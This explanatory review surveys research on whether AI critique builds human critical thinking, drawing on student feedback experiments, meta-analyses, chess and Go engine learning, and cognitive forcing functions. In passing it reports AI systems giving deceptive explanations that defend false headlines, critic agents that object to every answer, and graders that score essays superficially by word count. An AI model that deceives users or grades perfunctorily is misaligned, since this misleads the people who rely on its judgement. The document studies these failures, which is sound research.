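When the AI defended a false headline, people believed the headline less (by 0.35 points) if the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. There was no significant protection of this kind for true headlines. The researchers see the result for false headlines as a reason to teach people to recognise invalid arguments. That would help only partly, because a logical explanation can still rest on an invented fact, and catching that takes outside knowledge or a search.

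A wrong explanation might also teach people a bad method that they keep using. *Don't Be Fooled*, a 2025 experiment with 160 people, examined how incorrect explanations affect people's reasoning strategies and their knowledge of how to do a task. The term "misinformation effect" in its subtitle refers to this problem.

Questions aren't necessarily safer. The 2025 paper on deceptive explanations warns that misleading questions could be harder to notice, because they become part of a person's own thinking. Suppose an AI critic asks whether a medical trial was large enough to trust, when it was. A reader who begins to doubt the trial may come up with reasons to dismiss a sound result and then defend them as their own.

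## Does AI feedback on reading and writing build critical thinking?

AI feedback can help, at least for a few days and on similar work. In a small randomised experiment, students who spent two weeks getting AI criticism of their answers about research papers did better on a new paper without the AI. Other studies are much weaker evidence because every participant used the AI. The only one of them with a standardised test of critical thinking found no gain.

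In most of these studies, the AI comments on something the person wrote, so they are more direct evidence about AI critique than the news study is.

### Two weeks of criticism from AI readers

*LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 undergraduate and master's students who either had no training in critical reading or rated themselves average or worse at it. Over two weeks, the students read six short research papers, answered at least three questions about each, and revised their answers after getting feedback.

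The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of feedback. For 15 students, an AI agent playing a researcher from another field judged each answer and offered a better one. Another 15 got this feedback from three agents at once, each playing a researcher from a different field. The remaining 16 saw the same few reminders every time, such as a question about whether they had missed any important information.

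Before and after the two weeks, each student had 90 minutes to read a paper and answer one set question per section without the agents. Half the students got the two test papers in the opposite order, so an easier second paper can't explain the gains. Four doctoral students, who didn't know which answers came from before the training, graded them from 1 to 4 on five aspects of critical thinking, such as the use of evidence.

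| Feedback during training | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reminders | 2.56 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| One AI agent | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.67 |
| Three AI agents | 2.74 | 3.17 | 0.43 |

The difference in gains between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Fang and colleagues report effects of 1.18 standard deviations for one agent and 1.28 for three, which would be very large for two weeks of training, but these figures compare students with their own earlier scores and so include any improvement from practice alone. Subtracting the gain of the group with reminders leaves about 0.8 standard deviations for one agent and 0.4 for three. Those effects are still large, though with only 15 or 16 students per group, the true effects could be much smaller.

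The group with reminders fell behind even though its members answered and revised about 20 questions each, slightly more than the students with agents did. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the gap, which makes the comparison fairer than in the fractions experiments.

It is less clear what the students with agents learned. Every agent supplied an improved answer along with its criticism, so students may have learned mainly from the examples, as people did from AI-written cover letters. The test also favored these students. One sample question asked what a paper's introduction might imply for future research on technologies that involve several senses. Two weeks of reading comments from other disciplines would prepare a student to answer that, but answering it doesn't require finding anything wrong with the paper. And because the researchers supplied the questions, the test couldn't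 show whether students would think to ask them.

Students with agents also gave higher ratings on a critical thinking questionnaire, but it was closer to a satisfaction survey because most of its items were about the tool, such as "the system helps me reflect on my thinking".

Four of the 15 students with three agents complained of nitpicking. One said that all the feedback took the form "Yes, but", even on points they had already covered, and added, "I lose confidence in providing a complete answer in a single attempt." The agents' instructions probably caused this, because each agent had to judge the answer and then improve on it, with no option to say it was good enough. Nobody with a single agent made this complaint, although its instructions were almost the same, so three objections to every answer may be too many. A critic that always objects also can't teach people to recognise good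 work, which is part of critical thinking.

### Seven essays in a Chinese primary school

*Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied 260 pupils aged 11 to 13 who wrote seven essays by hand over three months. An AI tool read a scan of each essay and, in about 40 seconds, commented on the reasoning and suggested improvements, such as adding a counterargument. Pupils then revised the essay themselves before their teacher reviewed it.

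The pupils also filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to think critically before and after the three months. Their total scores barely changed (0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.39). Of the questionnaire's seven parts, "truth-seeking" rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and confidence in one's own thinking by about 0.2. "Cognitive maturity", roughly accepting that problems can be complicated, fell by about 0.15. That fall could easily be chance, since the researchers tested seven parts and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.019).

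Zhu and colleagues see the fall as a good sign, arguing that the feedback corrected pupils' overconfidence by showing them how complicated things are. But this is hard to reconcile with the rise in pupils' confidence. And a pupil who had learned to accept complexity should score higher on this part of the questionnaire.

The study had no comparison group of pupils who went through the same three months without the AI. Ordinary lessons, or just writing seven essays, could have produced any of these changes. Without that comparison, the pattern of results can't rule out general maturation, though the paper claims it does.

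The essay scores look more encouraging, but they may measure what pupils can do with AI help rather than on their own. Scores for critical thinking rose by 18% among the strongest pupils, 12% in the middle group and 8% among the weakest. Pupils had AI comments on every essay, and the paper doesn't say whether the scores come from first drafts or revised versions. First drafts would be more informative, because a pupil starting the seventh essay has to remember the advice on the previous six. But even first drafts would be hard to compare, because some tasks called for stories and others for practical writing, and it is easier to show critical thinking in some kinds of essay than in others.

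### "Are all of my answers correct?"

For *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) built ChatGPT into a one-semester statistics course at an American university as a Socratic "thinking partner", meant to probe students' reasoning instead of answering for them. Students were supposed to think alone first, then talk to the AI, then report what had changed in their thinking. Fourteen of them took the Watson-Glaser, a standardised test of critical thinking, at the start and end of the course.

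Their average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments, and rose from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. These changes could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, and 14 students are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. The students rated themselves much better at statistics and at using AI than they had at the start, so a study based only on self-ratings would have looked successful.

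Zahra and colleagues offer three explanations for the flat scores, which could all be true:

- A semester may be too short to improve scores on a test that deliberately avoids course content.
- Most students used the AI to confirm their answers, not to challenge their thinking.
- The course didn't assess how well students criticised the AI's output, which might have exercised the skills on the test.

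The explanation that students used the AI to confirm their answers matters most for AI critique. In the 442 messages the researchers examined, students typically pasted in a finished answer and asked something like "are all of my answers correct?" Many then copied the AI's reply underneath their own answer without revising anything. Students asked for general improvements in 97 messages and for specific ones in only 14.

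It is reasonable to ask an AI critic whether an answer is correct, and students who do so aren't necessarily seeking agreement, but a verdict leaves them little to work out. A few students asked more probing questions. One asked whether outliers could affect a sample of 12 more than a sample of 1,000. The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested, because they don't report whether such students improved more on the test.

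It also isn't obvious how to get more students to behave this way. Zahra and colleagues recommend giving marks for the quality of students' conversations with the AI. Their course already gave about five points per assignment for this, but most students still just asked the AI to check their work. The chatbot also ended many replies with a question like "Does that make sense?", and students said yes and moved on.

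### Arguing against an AI

Students can also practise by criticising what an AI has written. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had 36 master's students in Sweden ask a chatbot to argue for one of four claims, such as the claim that statistically non-significant results indicate "no difference". Each student then had six days to write a counterargument of at least 300 words without AI.

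Their teacher gave the counterarguments an average of 4.3 out of 5 for logic. Because the students' writing contained logic, Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the exercise promotes critical thinking. But master's students could presumably write logically before the course. Without an earlier essay or a comparison group, the study can only show that they can criticise an AI's argument when told to, and only if they did the work themselves. One student admitted to submitting AI-written text, which the researchers excluded. They also tried two AI-detection programs on the essays, but the programs' estimates differed by 26 percentage points on average.

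A classroom exercise in Mexico has similar limits. In *Thinking With AI* (Lengyel-Almos and Bravo-Anduaga, 2026), 33 students devised scenarios for governing outer space and then criticised AI-written ones. Their ratings of their own critical thinking rose by roughly 0.5 to 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale. They rated themselves immediately before and after the activity, when they could easily guess what it was supposed to improve.

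The Swedish study is more revealing about the quality of AI feedback. Six AI models graded the same counterarguments, and the researchers say the models' assessments generally agreed with human ones. Yet ChatGPT 5.1 Instant's scores averaged exactly 3 out of 5 on four of the six criteria, including logic, as they would if it gave every essay a 3. According to its comments on two essays, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant judged content by word count and references by looking for years or links, because the other criteria "require human judgment". Newer models may well do better, but a student who relied on grades like these would learn nothing about their own reasoning.

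### How an AI critic can find a weak argument

An AI critic needs to locate the step where an argument fails. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that tries to do this. The tool gives no feedback during writing and analyses the essay only when the writer asks.

The tool first identifies the essay's claims, the reasons for them, and which reason supports which claim. For example, a student might argue that schools should start later because teenagers learn better when they are rested, and a later start would let them sleep longer. The student might add that it would also ease morning traffic. The points about rest and sleep support the conclusion only together, while the point about traffic supports it separately. The tool records this difference so that it doesn't criticize one of the two linked points as an incomplete argument.

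It then checks each link separately. The AI model assumes that the reasons are true, writes out whether the conclusion follows from them, and labels the link valid or invalid. Hugenroth and colleagues found that the model did worse when it had to find and judge the links in one go. Because the model assumes the reasons are true, this step would miss a false one. For example, if a later start didn't make teenagers sleep longer, the tool wouldn't flag the error.

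Finally, the tool gives feedback in one of two ways. One version highlights the flaws and explains them. In the other, a chatbot asks the writer about one flaw at a time. For example, it asks how lighter traffic shows that schools should start later. The chatbot isn't allowed to give the answer, and it adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has described the problem in their own words.

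On 100 essays, the tool's map of which reasons supported which claims overlapped 91% with maps made by people. It judged validity correctly in 87 of 100 test pairs of statements. If it had the same error rate on full essays, and its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one link in about three out of four essays with ten links between statements (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

Everyday arguments may also be harder to judge than the test pairs, because most good reasons make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. A critic that applied strict logic would object to nearly all such arguments, and its users might complain of nitpicking, as Fang's students did.

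Seven people have tried the tool in a pilot. One who used the chatbot said it "let me think for myself". Another said it had asked a question that the essay answered in the next sentences. The pilot didn't test whether anyone argued better afterwards.

### What the meta-analyses are worth

Few studies test this question directly. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report encouraging gains, but these may be overstated. *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI* pooled 24 studies and found an average gain of 0.64 standard deviations in higher-order thinking, which includes analysis and evaluation. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* pooled 56 studies and found an average gain of 0.69 across all outcomes, with large gains in critical thinking. *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* pooled 68 studies and found an average gain of 0.45, but the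 effects were larger in short studies with few participants, which is often a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

These averages are probably much too high. According to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics, invented references and comparisons that couldn't show what the AI had contributed. In one underlying study, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. O'Neill is now pooling 44 well-designed experiments, and his preliminary average effect is roughly zero, with results ranging from very helpful to very harmful.

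In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies and claimed that ChatGPT improves higher-order thinking. The journal retracted it in April 2026 (Wang and Fan, *Retraction Note*, 2026). NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes the editor as saying that discrepancies undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The meta-analysis is no longer sound evidence that ChatGPT builds critical thinking, but many papers cited it before the retraction, and their readers may not know it was withdrawn.

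*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and coauthors, pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, reduced the average gain to about a third of its original size, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.32). This is close to the 0.18 that Contractor and Reyes calculated from randomised experiments. But Bartoš and coauthors expect the effect in a new study to fall anywhere between a loss of 1.5 standard deviations and a gain of 1.9.

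Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis expert at Northwestern University, says averaging all uses of AI in education is like asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on how people teach it. Research on automated writing feedback is a closer match for AI critique. Zhu and colleagues, who cite a 2024 meta-analysis of this research by Xue, say early work in the field focused mainly on fast, surface-level feedback, which is more relevant to grammar than to reasoning.

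### Does the skill transfer?

Fang's students took their final test within three days of the training. The test used the same types of question and paper as the training, and all the papers were about AI or chatbots. Zahra's students took a general reasoning test unrelated to their statistics course. It makes sense that the gain appeared on the test that more closely resembled the training. Zahra and colleagues cite meta-analyses from before chatbots, which found that explicit teaching and guided practice in argument improve critical thinking, but that the gains carry over to other subjects only when teachers plan for it.

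Still, something other than transfer may explain why the two studies' results differ. Zahra's study was much smaller, and its students mostly asked the AI to check their answers, whereas Fang's students had to revise theirs after every round of criticism. Zahra's students might have shown no gain on a statistics paper either.

Researchers could find out by repeating Fang's experiment with a harder test. A few months after the training, they could give students a news story about a medical trial, with several planted flaws, and ask only for their opinion of it. Students who had trained with an agent would need to find more of the flaws than students who had seen reminders, without objecting to more of the sound claims. An extra group that got the agent's improved answers but none of its criticism would show whether the criticism itself helped.

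## What do years of machine feedback in chess and Go show?

Chess and Go players have been learning from machines for much longer than students have been getting AI feedback on their essays. Professional Go players improved markedly after programs overtook them. The evidence from chess is less encouraging, because the best players improved gradually and it's unclear whether ordinary players who chose to get AI feedback learned more than they would have without it.

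A chess program can review a finished game move by move, showing how much each move helped or hurt and what would have been better. This is AI critique of a person's own work, but it also supplies the right answer. The program is also far stronger than any human player. Riedl and Bogert (2024) calculate in *Who Benefits from AI?* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, would win about 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a free program.

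Players may not use programs during tournament games, so those games show what people can do alone, and no other field has such a long record of this. Researchers can use today's programs to grade moves that people made long before such programs existed. The ban sometimes fails, and *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) showed that its grading method could detect a case of cheating in a professional Go match.

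### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program to grade 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It covered the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply once programs were stronger than people.

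Professionals also became more original. The researchers found that the first move to depart from every earlier game in their records began to come earlier in play. These new moves also got better. Before 2016 they scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, and afterwards only 0.09 points lower.

It is unlikely that players improved simply by reciting games from memory. About 40% of moves in the records matched the program's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best move. But players could still have copied the programs by reusing memorised patterns in one corner of the board, which can work well even when the rest of the board is new.

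Professional Go players all gained access to strong programs at about the same time, so this study has no comparison group. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) cites a study with one, in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs during military service didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs helped players improve, though soldiers may also have had less time for Go.

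Bilalić and colleagues also cite research by Choi and others in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. That looks more like professionals learning a set of better ideas than continuing to improve how they think.

The kind of feedback may have mattered. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. From October 2017, free programs also showed the chances of winning from any position and how the program would answer each alternative move. In the 2020 study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, play improved meaningfully only after these programs arrived. The researchers conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. But the programs also let players analyse their own games as often as they liked, which may have helped just as much.

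### Slower gains in chess

The first chess computers that people could buy played against their owners but didn't critique their moves. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but didn't reach the Soviet Union until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI*, used this delay to estimate the computers' effect on tournament players. While only the West had them, Western players gained about 11 rating points relative to Soviet players, enough to shift an even match to odds of roughly 52 to 48. The difference faded once both regions had the computers.

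Early chess computers always opened the same way when they played white, so people usually took white against them. Western players improved more with white than with black, which suggests that the computers contributed to their improvement, even though Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways.

Only players weaker than the available computers benefited from them, which narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players. But players with access to computers became worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders, probably because machines don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do.

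Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million chess moves played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players overall, the top 20 under 20, the top 20 over 65, and the opponents of all three groups. They expected players to improve faster in the late 1990s, when home computers could run strong programs, and again in the late 2010s, when neural-network programs appeared.

The best players mostly improved steadily. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, but the internet was also giving them easier access to chess knowledge at the time. Top players' accuracy rose along with the strength of the best available program (a correlation of 0.75), but any two things that rise over the same 36 years tend to be correlated. The neural-network programs brought no clear gain, and both top players and juniors played worse in 2020 and 2021. The researchers suggest that the pandemic and the spread of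 faster games may explain the decline.

Carlsen called the neural-network program AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player. In 2018 and 2019 he was on a record unbeaten run that eventually reached 125 games, yet his measured accuracy was slightly below that of his best years in the early 2010s. He may have changed less than he felt he had, or his new style may have given opponents harder problems, which a measure of his own accuracy would miss.

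Bilalić and colleagues offer a convincing reason why Go players gained so much more than chess players. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was rated about 2,000, while the best human was near 4,000. The new programs passed 5,000. Go professionals therefore had an excellent program to learn from almost immediately after having no useful one, whereas chess programs had already overtaken people by the mid-2000s. The chess researchers also left out the first ten moves of each game because top players know them so well, so they may have missed some of what players learned from programs.

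### Who asks for criticism?

These historical records show how groups of players changed, but not which players studied with a machine. Riedl and Bogert have data on individuals from Lichess, a free chess website where anyone can ask Stockfish to analyse a finished game. The site shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who, so the researchers looked at games against bots, where the person who asked for the analysis was almost certainly the human player. They collected 403,010 games from about 52,000 people over more than five years, up to each person's 50th game against a bot.

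The dataset spans five years, but individual players took an average of 53 days to play 50 games against bots, so it is mostly evidence about weeks or months of use.

Players asked for analysis of 15% of their games, and the most common number of analysed games per person was zero. They were about twice as likely to analyse a win (21%) as a loss (11%), even though players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses.

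This makes it hard to tell whether the feedback works. Someone who studies a painful defeat probably also solves puzzles, reads chess books and thinks harder during games. If that person improves, researchers may credit the AI with gains that came from motivation. Comparing each player's games with their own earlier ones controls for lasting differences between people, but not for changes in a player's motivation from month to month.

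Riedl and Bogert therefore used a statistical method called a control function. They first predicted when people would use the analysis feature from two factors that they assumed affected play only through use of the feature. One was whether the player had used the feature before, as a sign that they knew about it. The other was how many games other people analysed that day, which should fall when the site has technical problems. They then treated any use that these factors didn't predict as a stand-in for hidden influences such as motivation.

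In the second step, they added this unexplained use to their model of how accurately people played. Suppose a player is unusually keen one month, analyses many games and plays well. The simple comparison attributes the improvement to the analysis, while the corrected one attributes some or all of it to whatever made the player keen.

| Games the player had analysed | Simple estimate per game | Corrected estimate per game |
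|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Losses | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Wins | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. In the simple comparison, analysing ten losses was associated with half a point more accuracy, a small difference given that accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across games. After the correction, no kind of analysis made a difference. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the AI.

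This conclusion is reliable only if the correction is sound. Keen players are likely to discover the analysis feature sooner, so prior use may itself be a sign of motivation. The correction also appears to adjust for whether the player lost the game being scored, which could hide real learning, because a player who has learned something should lose less often. And the paper's results table marks some of the zeros as highly significant, which is impossible given their margins of error.

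Even if the correction is sound, the result reflects typical use of the feature. A player who spent an hour working out why they lost counts the same as one who clicked through a win for fun. The study therefore shows only that making an AI critic freely available may achieve little, not that using one carefully is pointless.

Riedl and Bogert's findings changed between versions, so it is worth checking which one is being cited. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, an earlier version, reported that feedback on losses improved later performance and feedback on wins made it worse. In the current version, both effects disappear once the researchers account for self-selection. Studying losses may still be good advice, but this result no longer supports it.

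### A wider skill gap and fewer openings

Riedl and Bogert also report that AI feedback widens the gap between stronger and weaker players. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. But the researchers acknowledge that these estimates don't correct for self-selection. Motivation, which accounted for the average gain, could also account for this difference, and stronger players might have pulled ahead without any AI. Gaessler and Piezunka found instead that chess computers helped weaker players catch up.

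The evidence that AI feedback makes people play more alike is somewhat better. Players who had analysed more games used a narrower range of openings as a group. To find out whether the feedback caused this, Riedl and Bogert looked at 42 major Lichess updates between 2020 and 2023. They counted 24 as related to AI feedback because the release notes mentioned "analysis", and used the other 18 for comparison.

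In the 15 days after an AI-related update, the diversity of openings across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.043). It rose by 0.19 after other updates and showed no clear change after randomly chosen dates. The fall was larger, at 0.27, when the comparison covered the 30 days before and after each AI-related update.

These results suggest that the feedback reduced diversity, but the argument has gaps. It assumes that the updates led people to analyse more games, and two weeks is a short time for people to change their openings. It is also odd that unrelated updates increased diversity. Riedl and Bogert suggest that these updates improved puzzles and other practice tools, which exposed players to more varied positions.

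Less diversity isn't always bad, since players may be abandoning poor openings. It is also consistent with the increase in originality among Go professionals, because the Go researchers compared each game with past games, while Riedl and Bogert compared games from the same day. If everyone abandons tradition for the same new ideas, originality rises and diversity falls.

### Help that players could request

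A randomised trial avoids self-selection. Stefanos Poulidis ran one with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish school experiment. They assigned 216 chess club members to one of two versions of a training app for 12 weeks. About half were 18 or younger, and all had trained for at least a year. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that participants could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

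*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, by the same researchers, describes the app both groups used. Everyone played against a program at their own level, and the app alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. Both groups got this AI critique, but one also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

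INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with a button for AI help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. Those with the button did better during training games but worse when tested without AI. The difference was still there weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They knew this was bad for them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked which kind of help they would choose for future training, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips.

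The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial were harmed less by having the button, but stronger players were harmed no less than weaker ones. So being good at a task may not stop people from relying on AI too much.

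Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. Playing less could then explain a little less than half of the difference between the groups. The rest is presumably due to how little students thought during the games they did play.

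The trial had no group that trained on the app without AI help, so it doesn't show that either form of help is better than plain practice. Glessmer notes that participants in both groups learned more than players outside the study, but the outside players didn't have the extra games or the bonuses, and may have been less keen to begin with. The trial is still strong evidence against adding an answer button to an AI critic.

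This test lasted much longer than the experiments that withdrew AI after minutes or hours, and its results make it less likely that people learn to use AI more sensibly as they get used to it. These students wanted to improve and understood the problem, yet they relied on the AI more each month.

### Practice records from competitive programming

Yao studied a similar situation among competitive programmers, who can use AI freely in practice but not in some supervised contests. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

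Among programmers who hadn't reached the supervised contests, those who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached them, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. For programmers who started after AI tools appeared and reached the university finals, a bigger shift towards these signs was associated with higher team scores, but this result is borderline (p = 0.055) and based on only 80 contest records.

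The signs may not reflect AI use. They didn't suddenly become more common when ChatGPT or GitHub's coding assistant came out. Newer programmers also differed most from older ones on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first answer.

Yao gives two possible explanations for why the finalists did well. One is selection by the qualifying rounds. The other is that people who know they will face a test without AI may practise in a way that prepares them for it. The data fit both, but the second is more relevant to other fields, because it would mean that regular tests without AI can change how people use AI the rest of the time.

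### What carries over to other work?

Few jobs regularly test people without AI, as chess does. A chess player who lets a program choose every move in training will soon have to play somebody without it. An editor who always has an AI critic may go years without judging a manuscript alone, and so has less reason to practise and fewer chances to notice a decline. The chess students relied on the button more over time even though they expected to play without it, which is a warning for jobs without such tests.

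Because of the ban, Lichess players had also made every decision in a game before they saw any criticism of it. A manager can ask AI for the weaknesses in a proposal before reading it, which makes the AI's list more like the answer button than the analysis of a finished game. The evidence from games is therefore most relevant to people who ask for criticism only after forming their own judgement.

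Games also have clear results. A player who misunderstands the program's advice will eventually lose some games because of it. Someone who approves a flawed business plan may not see it fail for years, and could then blame the economy. Without clear results, people can believe that AI critique is improving their judgement when it isn't.

Stockfish's advice is also so reliable that players can learn by assuming it is right and working out why. That habit would be dangerous with an AI critic that sometimes objects to sound arguments, because its users need to reject its bad objections as well as learn from its good ones. The records from chess and Go contain almost no information about people's ability to reject bad advice. These studies also don't test whether better players become better at evaluating claims outside the game.

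The loss of diversity might carry over more easily. Riedl and Bogert point out that millions of people now refine their writing and arguments with a handful of AI models. The effect could be weaker than in chess because there is rarely one best way to improve an essay, so language models give more varied feedback than a chess program does. But if all the members of a review panel have learned what to look for from the same model, they are more likely to miss the same flaws. A study that tested each person separately could show that everyone had improved without detecting this problem.

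## Which designs keep the person thinking?

Designers of AI tools can choose when the AI helps, what the person must do first, and how much of the answer the AI gives. These choices can matter a lot. For example, a button that revealed the best move roughly halved how much chess students learned. Experiments on reading, writing and decision-making suggest that people do more of their own thinking if they have to form a judgement before the AI helps. Most of these experiments lasted a single session.

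### Help at the start or at the end

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave people access to the same chatbot at different times. The 393 participants, all in the United States, each played a member of a city council. A company that had contaminated the city's water was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants used seven documents to write an essay on whether the city should accept. Some were relevant and reliable, such as a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, while others were not, such as an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

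The chatbot, GPT-4o, had all seven documents and answered whatever people asked, so the study tested an AI that gives answers rather than one that critiques. Participants could use it for the first third of their time, throughout, for the final third, or not at all. About half had 10 minutes for the task and the rest had 30. In a trial run with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. An AI model graded the essays, and its scores matched fairly well with those of a researcher who graded 100 of them.

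| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. They scored up to one point higher than people with no chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

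With 30 minutes, the order reversed. No two groups' 30-minute scores differed significantly, but the effect of the schedule changed with the time available, and that change is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The two groups that started with the chatbot averaged about 1.2 points less than the two that started alone, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8. That comparison is more convincing than one between any two single groups, but less convincing than if it had been chosen before seeing the results.

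The early-access and late-access groups are the most informative. When given 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, so only the order differed. The late-access group scored 1.3 points higher.

Among people who started alone, those with 30 minutes came up with about two more arguments of their own than those with 10, but the extra time added almost none among people who started with the chatbot. A lack of material doesn't explain this, because the chatbot showed people with continuous access an average of 6.7 valid arguments and their essays contained only 4.4.

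With 30 minutes, people with continuous access also opened fewer documents while writing (an average of 2.4, compared with 3.6 for people with no chatbot). They remembered fewer documents afterwards and were worse at judging which ones were trustworthy (34% correct, compared with 44%). Yet more of them said they used the chatbot to check facts or summarise documents than to supply text for the essay. Even this modest use may have led people to settle on a view of the question too early.

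Late access had a different benefit, which was to make essays less one-sided. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end made as many arguments as people without it, but their numbers of arguments for and against the offer were closer. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added about two in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's responses. These essays improved with the chatbot's help, and Zhi and colleagues didn't test whether people would look for the other side of the next question themselves. A balanced essay also isn't always better reasoned, since the evidence may favour one side.

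People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with the chatbot schedule, so a survey would have missed most of this.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a conclusion. Doctors had long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

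In one experiment, 199 participants looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and explained its choice, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw this advice immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

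| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Advice shown with a forcing function | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |

Forcing functions reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people using them still did much worse than those with no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing functions found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its advice immediately. That difference may be due to chance, or people may have rejected some good advice. Forcing functions are therefore most useful where missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether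 deciding first works better than just waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, people rated their liking for the forcing functions at 3.62 out of 5 and for the immediate advice at 3.78, a gap that could be chance. They rated working without AI clearly lower, at 3.13, even though it protected them best from the AI's errors. A company that chooses features by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

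The researchers also worried that forcing functions mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Those people did gain more than others on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of forcing people to think during AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people review five AI-written drafts and the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

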